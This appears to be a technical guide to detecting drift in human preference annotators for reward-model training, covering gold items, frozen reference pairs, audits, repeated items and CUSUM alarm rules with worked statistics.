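The error rate is also hard to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real rates between 5% and 20%, while Gao and colleagues cite 20–40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the Anthropic dataset that Wu used. These figures probably differ partly because two people can sincerely prefer different answers, which makes it unclear what counts as an error. Correcting for errors changes an observed share of 60% to 61% if the assumed error rate is 5%, but to 100% if it is 40%.

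Developers can also discard labels that look unreliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, keeping only pairs with a clear winner improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random errors, which were just as common among the clear pairs. The filter used the reward model that defined the right answers, which real projects don't have.

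Other methods let the error rate vary with the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the prompt and the two answers to estimate the chance that each label is reversed. In principle, such a method could learn that errors are more common when the shorter answer is better. But a developer can't tell from pooled labels alone whether annotators always preferred long answers or started to in the third month. The developer would also need dates or outside evidence of the right choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes learning accurately from labels with content-dependent errors as an open problem.

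### Giving older labels less weight

If preferences change over time, a developer can use the date of each label in training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modified direct preference optimisation so that older labels count for less. A label from time step $t$ has the weight

$$\gamma^{T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In several of their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.95, which halves a label's weight about every 14 steps.

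The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B with a penalty strength of 0.1. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 pairs of answers over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step, and a different one supplied them afterwards. They varied how often the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100% of pairs, then measured how well the trained model predicted the newer preferences.

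The weighted method was up to about 20 points more accurate than ordinary training when the change came late and affected most pairs. The methods did about equally well when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. In another experiment, labels shifted gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was more than 60% accurate, while ordinary training was about 55% accurate. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference.

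All of these changes were simulated, and most were far larger than the drift in the length example. The results at 70% or below suggest that ordinary training can still work despite a fairly large change in labels, but the simulation didn't isolate a single trait such as length. It also treated the newest preferences as correct, which is wrong if annotators have drifted from the guidelines.

Suppose the length example covers 100 time steps and the developer uses a $\gamma$ of 0.95. Labels from the second half then have about 93% of the total weight. The weighted share for the longer answer is 69% instead of 60%, which nearly doubles the length bonus, from 0.41 to 0.78. The weighting also discards information. By Kish's formula, the 100 steps are equivalent to about 39 equally weighted ones.

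A later method, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), converts the scores people give while watching an agent into comparisons. It compares only moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standard has had little time to change. A labelling project could similarly compare only ratings from the same session. This would reduce the effect of annotators becoming stricter or more lenient, but not the effect of a growing preference for longer responses.

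*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that annotators' response times can help a reward model adapt to preferences it hasn't seen. *PEARL* (2026) simulates preferences that change over three rounds of training and then settle. Its method finished with an average reward 3.6 points higher than a simpler method's. The paper rules out indefinite drift as unrealistic, although the share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena's fixed pairs rose for more than a year.

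### From real annotators to a trained model

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of real people. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

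The researchers then trained simple models to predict the participants' choices. The models' error rates were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for stable people. Someone who answers inconsistently is harder to predict even if their underlying preferences never change, so this difference alone isn't evidence of drift. But the errors for the unstable group also increased over time, as they would if people were moving away from the choices the models had been trained on.

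This links measured changes in human judgment to a model's performance, but the participants weren't a labelling workforce and the models didn't write answers. No published study appears to trace measured drift in a real labelling workforce to the behaviour of a language model trained on its labels. OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy whole sentences, but its labellers may never have changed their standard, so it doesn't establish that link.

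A developer with dated labels could test the link directly by asking the original annotators to relabel a random sample of pairs from the first month, without showing them their earlier choices. It could then train one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, using the same prompts, answers and settings. Because only the labels would differ, longer answers from the second model to fresh prompts would point to a change in the annotators' choices. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much two models differ by chance. Having the annotators label the sample twice within the same month would show how much of the change in labels was ordinary inconsistency.

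## Which checks to run during production, and what each can detect

Held-back labels can't reveal drift, so a developer who wants to catch it before training has to take separate measurements during labelling. Several kinds of check can help, and each holds something constant, such as the correct answer or the pair of responses, so that a change in the results has fewer possible causes.

### Gold items and why they tend to be easy

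A gold item is a task with a known answer. Managers mix gold items into production without telling annotators which tasks they are, and track the share that each annotator gets right. A fall in that share suggests that the annotator has become less careful or no longer applies the standard behind the answers. Once the answers exist, gold items add little work. If an annotator does 1,000 tasks a week, 30 gold items take up 3% of the work.

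Known answers are harder to find because preferences often have none, so projects tend to use as gold items the pairs on which trusted reviewers agree. If five reviewers label each candidate pair, all five will agree on 77% of clear pairs, where 95% of people prefer the same answer, but on only about 9% of close pairs, where 60% do. If production contains equal numbers of clear and close pairs, and the project keeps only the pairs on which all five agree, about 90% of the gold items will be clear ones. An annotator with typical preferences would then score about 91% on the gold items, but choose the more popular answer in only 77.5% of production pairs. Selecting for agreement therefore recreates the onboarding check's mismatch with production, even though every candidate came from current production.

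Drift also has very little effect on labels for easy items, just as it has little effect on marks for clear cases in exams. The length bonus of 0.41 from the earlier example would cut the share of people choosing a shorter, better answer from 60% to 50% on a close pair, but only from 99% to 98.5% on an easy one. A project would need thousands of judgments to detect the change on easy pairs.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two criteria for choosing gold items for preference labelling. The answer should be nearly certain, because nobody can distinguish a thoughtful choice from a guess on a pair that splits people evenly. The items should also have the same format and distribution as the ordinary work. Otherwise annotators can recognise the gold items and save their effort for those.

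To find such items, the researchers used a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer, and picked the pairs where the model was most confident. Experts can then remove unsuitable pairs. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. The researchers recommend using from a few tens of items up to about a hundred, since annotators can exploit a very small set more easily.

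Gold items drawn from the most certain tenth of pairs can look just like production tasks, but they won't include the close calls that make up much of the work. A reward model trained on earlier labels may also be certain because of a learned bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Annotators who picked up the same bias would then do well on the gold items.

The researchers tested their method with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each person completed nine tasks, judging which of two responses was safer. Two of the tasks were gold items, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The gold items looked like any other task for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same items with an added instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the seven ordinary tasks.

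| Type of gold item | Both gold items right | At least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Includes an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who failed either type of check did worse on the rest of the work. The evidence that disguised items were better at identifying these people is weak, because the difference between those who passed and those who failed was only about 4 points larger for disguised items. The standard error of that 4-point gap would be about 5 points even if each group of 45 had split evenly between passing and failing. The added instructions may also have confused careful people. In the published version, one instruction was to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response.

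The ordinary tasks were also clear-cut, because the researchers used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore shows that easy gold items can predict accuracy on other fairly easy items within one short session. It didn't test whether easy gold items predict performance on close calls or detect a change over months.

The paper's mathematical results concern pay and assume that annotators dislike financial risk and weigh the bonus against the effort of earning it. A test with more gold items measures effort more precisely, so an annotator can work closer to the pass mark without much risk of losing the bonus. Adding gold items therefore doesn't guarantee more effort unless the pass mark is high enough. The experiment didn't test this prediction because it used the same number of gold items for everyone.

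### Making gold items more like the work

Projects can reduce the mismatch by regularly drawing new candidates from current production. As the example with five reviewers shows, this isn't enough if they then discard every pair that causes disagreement. They also need to set quotas by topic and difficulty and report accuracy separately for each group. Otherwise, the overall score could stay stable while accuracy on programming questions falls.

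For close pairs, where no single choice counts as an error, a project can check whether an annotator's answers as a whole fit the distribution of reviewers' answers. Suppose reviewers split 70/30 on each of 50 pairs. An annotator with similar preferences would choose the majority's answer about 35 times, and usually between 29 and 41 times. Someone who guessed would average 25. Choosing the majority's answer all 50 times would also be unusual, and might mean that the annotator has very typical preferences or is copying a chatbot that favours popular answers.

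This method needs more reviewers because five labels can't distinguish a 70/30 split from a 60/40 one. A project may need 20 or more labels for each close pair. Reusing each gold item with many annotators recovers some of the cost, but people may recognise items that appear often, or discuss them with one another. Projects therefore have to retire gold items. An item is a good candidate for retirement if annotators' accuracy on it rises sharply while their accuracy on new items stays level.

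### Frozen reference items

A frozen reference item is a fixed pair of answers that annotators judge again in successive periods. It doesn't need a correct choice, because the project looks for changes in annotators' choices. Frozen items are therefore particularly useful for close pairs, which are hard to use as gold items.

The best items isolate a preference that might change. For example, a project could collect pairs of equally good answers in which one is longer, and similar pairs that differ in warmth, formatting or caution. If annotators choose the longer answer in 50% of the length pairs in March and 57% of the same pairs in June, they have probably come to value length more. Improvement in the model can't explain the rise, because the answers haven't changed.

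Suppose 100 annotators each judge 20 such pairs every month, giving 2,000 judgments. Chance would typically move the pool's share by about 1.6 points between months, so a rise of 7 points would stand out. One annotator's share, based on only 20 judgments, has a standard error of about 11 points. With frozen items, you can therefore detect a shift in the pool long before you can tell which annotators have shifted.

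A shift can also come from new annotators or new guidelines. The project can check for the influence of new annotators by repeating the calculation using only people who worked in both periods. To check for the influence of new guidelines, it needs frozen judgments from just before and just after the guidelines took effect.

Frozen items also become less useful with age. An answer about the latest version of a programming language may be correct in March and wrong by June, and annotators may start to recognise writing from an old model. Annotators who remember an item may repeat their earlier choice, which would make their standards look steadier than they are. Showing each item to different people in each period reduces this problem, provided the project assigns the items at random.

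A more basic limitation is that frozen pairs don't cover new types of work. If they are all short factual answers, they can't measure how well annotators judge long programs. A project can add pairs from current production while keeping most of the old ones, so that each new set overlaps with the last. It can also use results on frozen items to correct other ratings, as Chen and colleagues did when they removed most of the upward trend in rejections on Chatbot Arena.

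### Audit samples

An audit sample is a fresh random sample of production tasks that trusted reviewers label again. It has the same mix of topics and difficulty as the current work, so it can reveal problems that gold and frozen items miss. The reviewers shouldn't see the original labels, which might influence them. If they review only suspicious labels, they will learn little about errors in labels that look normal.

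Agreement between annotators and reviewers can fall because the annotators have changed, the items have become harder or the reviewers have changed. Having two reviewers label part of the sample helps separate these causes. If agreement among reviewers falls as much as agreement between annotators and reviewers, the items have probably become harder. Reviewers should also judge frozen items regularly, since their standards can drift.

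Audits are expensive because they take up reviewers' time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to assess one annotator. In their model, the annotator labels a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Careful labels still vary because people's preferences differ. If 70% of the population prefers answer A, a careful annotator chooses A with probability 0.7.

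The researchers proved that any test for telling a careful annotator from a less careful one has a minimum error rate, even if the tester knows how the population would split on every pair. They calculated this minimum for four preference datasets, mostly using reward models to estimate the split. On three of them, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels to make the combined chance of a wrong verdict reasonably low. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

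An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week might therefore need several hundred of them checked every week. According to the paper, a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then have to decide how to assess the experts.

This is a strong reason not to grade each annotator by weekly audit, but a much weaker reason not to audit the project as a whole. If 100 annotators each have three labels checked, and about 73% of the 300 match, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large fall in the quality of the whole dataset, although three labels are too few to assess any one person.

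### Repeated items

As an alternative to expert checks, Liu and colleagues propose measuring self-consistency by giving annotators a random selection of their own earlier items again. This uses the annotators' time instead of the reviewers', and it doesn't count an unusual preference as an error. Two formulas show why it can also require fewer items. If the population prefers answer A with probability $p$, and the expert prefers it with probability $p_e$, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

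$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a repeated item, the probability that the annotator gives the same label twice is

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Careful people change their label with probability $\delta/2$. The number multiplying $\eta$ determines how much a loss of care changes agreement. On a close pair, $c$ is near zero, so comparing the annotator's label with an expert's is a poor test of the annotator's care. Self-consistency works better than comparison with an expert whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than the average value of $c$.

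The table applies these formulas to an annotator who is careful on every item and one who is careful on 80% of them. The last column gives the estimated number of items a project would need to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Agreement, careful on all | Agreement, careful on 80% | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split people 70/30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | About 10,000 |
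| Expert, pairs that split people 95/5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeats, careful people change 5% of labels | 95.0% | 86.0% | About 110 |
| Repeats, careful people change 20% of labels | 80.0% | 74.0% | About 530 |

The advantage of repeats depends heavily on how consistent careful people are. Participants in the kidney-allocation study were less consistent on difficult choices, so both checks could be weaker on close pairs. The model doesn't account for this because it uses a single value of $\delta$ for every pair.

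The model also treats careless labels as random choices. An annotator who always chose the longer answer would label repeated pairs consistently and pass, as would one who pasted every pair into a chatbot that made the same choice each time. Reversing the order of the answers on the second showing would expose an annotator who always picks the left-hand one, but not the other two.

The researchers proved their error bounds under these assumptions and compared the methods by calculation on existing datasets. The comparison therefore doesn't show how working annotators respond to repeats. They might remember their earlier choices or, if pay depended on consistency, write them down. Paying for consistency would also discourage them from correcting a judgment they now think was wrong.

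To detect drift, a project needs to compare how annotators relabel the same items after different intervals, as in the research on TREC assessors. If an annotator changes more labels after three months than after a week, and most of the extra changes favour longer answers, drift is a more likely cause than forgotten guidelines.

### Overlap between annotators

Overlap is the share of production items that a project gives independently to two or more annotators. The project should choose these items at random, because overlap limited to difficult pairs would make the whole workforce look inconsistent. Labelling 15% of the items twice adds 15% to the number of labels, but developers can use the extra labels in training.

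Falling agreement may mean that the items are harder, that annotators are less careful or that their standards have diverged. Comparing agreement within and between groups of annotators can help distinguish these causes. Suppose experienced annotators agree with one another on 75% of pairs, as do recent recruits, but the two groups agree on only 62% of the pairs both have labelled. Each group then has its own consistent standard, and the lower agreement between groups probably comes from differences between their annotators.

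If all annotators drift in the same direction, overlap won't reveal it. Suppose two annotators choose between equally good answers, at first without regard to length, and agree half the time. If both later choose the longer answer with probability 0.7, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A manager would see agreement improve while the labels became biased towards length. Frozen items could reveal this shift, because they let the manager compare the group's choices with its earlier ones.

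### Time per item and other records

Labelling software can record how long each task takes, when it is done, which side the annotator chooses and how often they select options such as "negligibly better". These records cover every task and are easy to collect. They help identify work that needs closer inspection, but they seldom show whether a label is good.

Time per item is especially ambiguous. An annotator who speeds up may have become more skilled, may be skipping parts of the answers, or may have received shorter ones. Dividing the time by the number of words removes some of the effect of length, but a short mathematical proof can still take longer to judge than a long travel guide. Time per item may also fail to reveal chatbot use, because an annotator who uses one could take any amount of time.

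How often an annotator chooses each side of the screen is easier to interpret. If the software places the answers at random, each side should contain the better one equally often. An annotator with no position bias would usually choose the left-hand answer in about 47–53% of 1,000 pairs, so a rate of 56% is good evidence of bias. This check needs no gold items, but it does not detect a growing preference for long or flattering answers.

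Detailed tracking can be intrusive, as the claims against Scale AI suggest, and annotators who know that managers watch their speed may slow down without reading more carefully. Projects should therefore check a sample of an annotator's labels before penalising them for unusual timing.

### Language models as monitors

Comparing every production label with a language model's choice is far cheaper than having a human review them all, and it may help a project find batches that need an audit. But the model's choices are biased too, and high agreement could mean that annotators are copying answers from a similar model. Providers can also update hosted models, so agreement may fall because the model changed rather than the annotators.

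*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a related problem in monitoring AI products. When a company uses a strong language model to score its product's answers and the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. Li's method keeps a separate set of answers with fixed human ratings. After every few production items, the current judge rescores one of these answers, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ratings.

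A decline in the product can't change that gap, because the set doesn't include the product's new answers, so if the gap changes, the judge must have changed. When both the product's scores and the gap trigger alarms, the method attributes the drop in scores to the judge, unless the alarm for the gap comes too long after the alarm for the scores.

Li tested the method on simulated streams built from real model scores, with 60 runs per condition. In one test, a different version of Gemini replaced the original judge. With 200 reference items and one check for every five production items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 reference items and one check for every twenty production items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

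A stricter scoring prompt made attribution harder because it made the product look worse. With the more frequent checks and a wait of up to 300 items for the second alarm, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong model score everything. Infrequent checks were cheaper but increased the risk of wrong attribution. In another simulation, where the judge became harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs because the alarm for the judge came too late.

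These results support using a fixed set of items, but the method assumes that the human ratings remain a valid standard. Li acknowledges that the result becomes harder to interpret if that standard changes. A project that monitors human annotators can't assume this, so it must have current annotators judge the fixed items again and compare their new choices with the original ones. A language model can serve as an additional fixed reference if its weights, settings and prompt stay the same.

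Overall agreement between annotators and an unchanged model can still fall if the tasks shift towards topics on which they agree less. The project should therefore compare agreement within each topic and use the frozen items to check whether annotators have changed.

People also can't repeat checks as often as a model can. With one frozen reference item for every five ordinary ones, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would judge all 200 reference items every week and soon remember many of them. A human version of the method has to give each person fewer checks and combine results across annotators, so it takes longer to detect a change in one annotator.

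### Reading the checks together

The results are usually more informative together than any one of them is alone. The table assumes that the project assigns items to annotators at random and records changes to the guidelines.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on frozen items move in one direction, while the production mix is stable | Annotator drift | Repeat the comparison with people present in both periods |
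| Frozen items are steady, but audit agreement falls | Task shift | Compare results by topic and check whether reviewers also agree less |
| One group moves on frozen items and the others don't | Workforce change | Check who joined or left, and whether accounts have changed hands |
| Frozen items move for everyone, while overlap agreement stays high | Shared annotator drift | Look for a common cause, such as feedback, workload or an informal rule |
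| Gold accuracy is high, but audit agreement falls | Gold items are too easy, outdated or recognisable | Test new items from current production |
| Agreement on repeats falls, with no common direction | Less care, or more close pairs | Repeat some older items and check recent working conditions |
| Annotators are steady on frozen items, but reviewers move | Reviewer drift | Have other reviewers label part of the audit again |
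| Frozen items move just after new guidelines | Intended change | Check that the movement matches the new rule, then update the gold answers |

A fall in audit agreement can have several causes at once. For example, a project might recruit programmers when it adds programming tasks, and agreement could then fall because of the new people, the new tasks or both. Giving some old tasks to the recruits and some new ones to the existing annotators would help separate the two effects. Otherwise, even a large audit could leave the cause uncertain.

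Stable choices on frozen items are also weaker evidence against drift when the production tasks are new. Annotators may keep the same standard for familiar answers but develop a poor standard for new material, such as long conversations about health. This pattern matches task shift in the table, which is a reasonable first diagnosis, but the project would need to freeze some of the new conversations and track choices on them before it could rule out drift on that material.

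A project with 100 annotators, each labelling 1,000 pairs a week, might include 30 gold items, 20 frozen items and 50 repeats in each person's weekly work. These would take up 10% of the labelling time. Auditing three labels per person would add 300 reviews a week, and having a second reviewer label 100 of those items would bring the total to 400. If the budget were smaller, the project could reduce the gold items first, since the frozen items and audits are more useful for distinguishing drift from task shift.

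## When to raise an alarm and what to do with the affected labels

An annotator with a steady 10% error rate on gold items will sometimes miss three in a row, and one whose error rate has doubled can still get every gold item right for an afternoon. A manager therefore needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors reflects a real change rather than chance. One common rule is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the evidence of a higher error rate after every gold item and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

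### A running total of errors

The chart compares two error rates, such as a normal 10% and the 20% that the manager wants to catch. An error is twice as likely at 20%, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693, to the total. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 20%, so it subtracts 0.118, because ln(0.80/0.90) is −0.118. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same weights for monitoring surgeons. If $w_n$ is the weight for the latest item, the new total is

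$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + w_n)$$

Starting from zero, one error raises the total to 0.693, and two correct answers lower it to 0.458. Two more errors raise it to 1.844, a correct answer lowers it to 1.726, and another two errors raise it to 3.112. With a threshold of 3, these five errors in eight items would raise an alarm. The total can't fall below zero, so months of good work don't offset later errors.

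A higher threshold $h$ causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. On average, each item adds 0.0444 to the total when the error rate is 20%, and subtracts 0.0367 when it is 10% (ignoring the floor at zero). An approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald then gives

$$\text{items to detect} \approx \frac{h-1+e^{-h}}{0.0444}, \qquad \text{items per false alarm} \approx \frac{e^{h}-h-1}{0.0367}$$

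| Threshold | Gold items to detect the change | Gold items per false alarm | Labels before detection, if 5% are gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 440 | 920 |
| 5 | 90 | 3,900 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 158 | 81,000 | 3,200 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about nine times rarer.

The approximation assumes that the total stops exactly at the threshold, but it overshoots a little, so the true averages are longer. In simulations of a similar chart, *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) found that the approximation could seriously underestimate the time between false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026) show in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the average interval between false alarms is at least $e^h$, or 148 items for a threshold of $h = 5$. By a bound in *Sequential change-point detection*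 (2022), the average delay is at most the sum of the threshold and the average overshoot, divided by 0.0444. One error adds 0.693 to the total, so the overshoot can't exceed 0.693 and the average delay is at most 128 items. A project can get closer figures by simulating its own chart.

An inaccurate baseline can matter more than the approximation. If the annotator's true error rate was 12% all along, not the assumed 10%, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 960 items instead of every 3,900. Managers who take the 10% from onboarding scores risk this error, because the scores of annotators who pass understate their error rates on average. The same chart also detects larger changes sooner, taking about 23 items to detect a rise to 40% but about 260 to detect a rise to 15%.

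The mix of gold items can also cause false alarms. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 heart surgery scenarios and found that the mix of patients affected how often a chart raised false alarms, even though the chart adjusted for each patient's risk. A project can make the same adjustment by giving each type of gold item its own expected error rate. Suppose that rate is 4% for easy items and 30% for hard ones, and the chart is set to detect the same proportional rise in the odds of an error as before. An error then adds 0.76 on an easy item and 0.49 on a hard one, while a correct answer subtracts 0.05 on an easy item and 0.32 on a hard one.

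A second chart can watch for sudden improvement, which may mean that an annotator has learned to recognise the gold items.

### How long to hold labels

If gold items make up 5% of the work and the alarm is delayed by 90 gold items, the annotator produces about 1,800 labels before it. About 1,700 of these are ordinary labels, and the higher error rate makes roughly 170 more of them wrong. This number could be higher if the gold items are easier than the ordinary work.

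A project that trains on labels as they arrive will have used most of the affected labels before it learns of the problem, as happened in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. To avoid this, it must either hold labels back for about as long as detection takes or be able to remove them later. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, an average detection delay of 1,800 labels is nearly two weeks. Some delays will be much longer than the average, so many alarms would still come after a two-week hold had ended.

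Holding labels makes the training data out of date, because the model whose answers people compare keeps improving. If a new version comes out every week, a two-week hold means that the reward model always learns from answers that are two versions old. The project could instead train on recent labels provisionally. If some of those labels turn out to be bad, however, deleting them from the dataset does not remove their influence from a reward model that has already learned from them, so the project would have to retrain that model and any language model trained against it. The project could use provisional labels for experiments and use only labels that have completed the hold for a model it plans to release.

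### Windows, moving averages and repeated tests

The simplest alternative to CUSUM is a fixed window, such as counting the errors in each week's 50 gold items and raising an alarm at 11 or more. A steady annotator with a 10% error rate would trigger a false alarm about every 5,300 items. The rule would take about 120 items to detect a rise to 20% and about 420 to detect a rise to 15%. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval would take about 97 and 290 items, because it carries evidence over from one week to the next.

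Fixed windows do much worse when each window contains few errors. Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, simulated a medical practice whose rate of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. With 26 relevant patients a quarter, the expected quarterly number of unnecessary scans rose only from about 1.5 to 3. They set every method to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over five years.

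| Method | Quarters to detect the rise |
|---|---|
| Fixed window | 23.0 |
| CUSUM, updated after every patient | 6.7 |
| Weighted moving average | 5.5 |

The moving average gives older results progressively less weight. It was slightly faster than CUSUM here, but Inadomi and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the two performed similarly. They also found the moving average easier to read because it shows an estimated rate, while the CUSUM total has no obvious meaning. That matters if a manager has to discuss the chart with an annotator.

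Rerunning an ordinary significance test whenever a new result comes in can cause many false alarms, because each test adds a small chance of one. Li, whose method monitors AI judges, ran such a test on a rolling window at the 5% level, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its error guarantee holds however often someone checks the results. One version works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. The stake doubles after each error and shrinks to 0.889 of its value after each correct answer. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889, or 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

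This simple bet is the CUSUM without the floor at zero, so a run of good results lowers the stake and delays detection of a later rise in errors. After 500 gold items at a 10% error rate, the logarithm of the stake would average about −18, and detecting a rise to 20% would take about another 480 items. Li's method limits the loss by choosing each bet from past results, and it can bet nothing when those results show no sign of change. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes "e-detectors", a wider family that includes CUSUM and can also work without an exact model of the data.

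Anytime-valid tests aren't always slower in practice. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method related to CUSUM, and calibrated it to limit false alarms. With that calibration, it detected one real change in the AI judge only 8% of the time.

### Watching a hundred annotators

False alarms increase with the number of charts. If 100 steady annotators each label 50 gold items a week, a threshold of 3 produces about 11 false alarms a week across the project. A threshold of 5 produces 1.3 a week, and a threshold of 8 produces one about every 16 weeks. With a threshold of 8, however, each annotator whose work declines would produce about 3,200 labels before the alarm.

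A project can instead limit the share of its alarms that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. If it can estimate in advance how often annotators change, it can calculate the probability that each annotator has changed and raise an alarm when that probability reaches, say, 90%. Halme and Koivunen report that a single threshold of this kind is enough to control the false discovery rate. With a 90% threshold, at most about 10% of alarms would be false, provided the advance estimate is right.

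Without such an estimate, some methods raise their thresholds over time, so they are slow to detect late changes. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* controls a looser measure that allows a larger share of false alarms the longer monitoring continues.

Pooling everyone's results detects shared drift much sooner. With 5,000 gold items a week, the pooled error rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a shared rise from 10% to 12% would be clear within a week. But if one annotator's rate doubles while the other 99 stay the same, the pooled rate rises by only 0.1 points, which is too little to notice. Li found a similar problem with AI products. When quality fell slightly on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but separate monitors for each topic could.

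The best way to combine charts depends on how many people have changed. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all changed. Methods that ignore weak signals detected the change fastest when only one stream changed, while a method that combines small signals improved as more streams changed. A simpler method adds up the individual CUSUM totals and also works when people change at different times. A project could run it for the whole workforce and for each site and language, alongside the individual charts.

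CUSUM also works on frozen reference items, where the project tracks choices instead of errors. For example, it could be used to detect a rise from 50% to 57% in how often annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers. Each choice of the longer answer adds 0.131 to the running sum, and each choice of the shorter one subtracts 0.151. With a threshold of 5, detection takes about 410 judgments. If 100 annotators each judge 20 such pairs a month, the pool reaches that number in about six days, while a single annotator would need about 20 months. This assumes that the judgments are independent, so reusing the same few pairs would make the chart less reliable.

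### How often to run expensive checks

Gold items arrive continuously, but an audit by trusted reviewers is expensive, so a project has to decide how often to run one. Zhang and Esposito gave a rule for this in October 2026. If each check costs $c$, the weekly cost of checking every $h$ weeks is $c/h$. Between checks, uncertainty about quality grows. If $q$ is the variance of the change in one week and $k$ converts squared error into money, that uncertainty costs an average of $kqh/2$ a week. The total is lowest when

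$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}$$

For example, an audit of 300 labels might cost $900, and the annotators' agreement with reviewers might typically drift by 1 percentage point a week, so $q$ is 1. If an error of 1 point in the estimated agreement costs the project $50 a week, and an error of 2 points costs $200, $k$ is 50. The rule gives an interval of six weeks, at which checks and uncertainty each cost $150 a week. Checking every three or twelve weeks would raise the total only from $300 to $375, so rough estimates of $k$ and $q$ may be good enough.

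Zhang and Esposito derived the rule for an AI agent that changes over time. It applies to annotators only if the weekly changes are random, with no trend. A steady trend, like the one in Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes, builds up faster than the rule assumes. A sudden change, such as a new team starting work, calls for an immediate check. The reviewers' own standards must also stay constant, which the project can test with frozen items.

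Sampling error must also be small compared with the drift between checks. In the example it isn't, because an audit of 300 labels has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Zhang and Esposito's full formula accounts for this error and gives about five weeks, so the simple rule is still a fair guide. The hardest quantity to estimate is $q$, and their estimate for the agent was imprecise and depended on a few abrupt changes.

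They also prove that evaluation has no value if nobody can act on the result. For a labelling project, this means setting aside reviewers' time for relabelling as well as for audits.

### From an alarm to the affected labels

When an alarm sounds, the project should first keep the annotator's recent labels out of training. It can then give the annotator another 50 gold items from current production and treat the alarm as confirmed if at least eight are wrong. An annotator whose true error rate is 20% would fail this retest about 81% of the time, and one still at 10% would fail about 12% of the time. The retest shouldn't count the results that triggered the alarm, since the project selected them for being bad.

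If the retest confirms the alarm, the project team needs to find the cause by comparing gold, frozen and audited items, as described in the previous section. The team also needs to estimate when the change began. Halme and Koivunen show that the CUSUM total equals the largest sum obtainable from any starting point up to the present, so the best estimate is the first item after the total last stood at zero.

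The estimated start date of the drift may be off by dozens of gold items, or many hundreds of ordinary labels, and gradual drift has no single starting date. Reviewers should therefore relabel random samples from before and after the estimated date. With 200 labels from each period, the margin of error for each agreement rate is about 6 percentage points. If reviewers agree with 75% of the original labels in the first sample and 60% in the second, the project can sample the weeks in between to narrow down the date.

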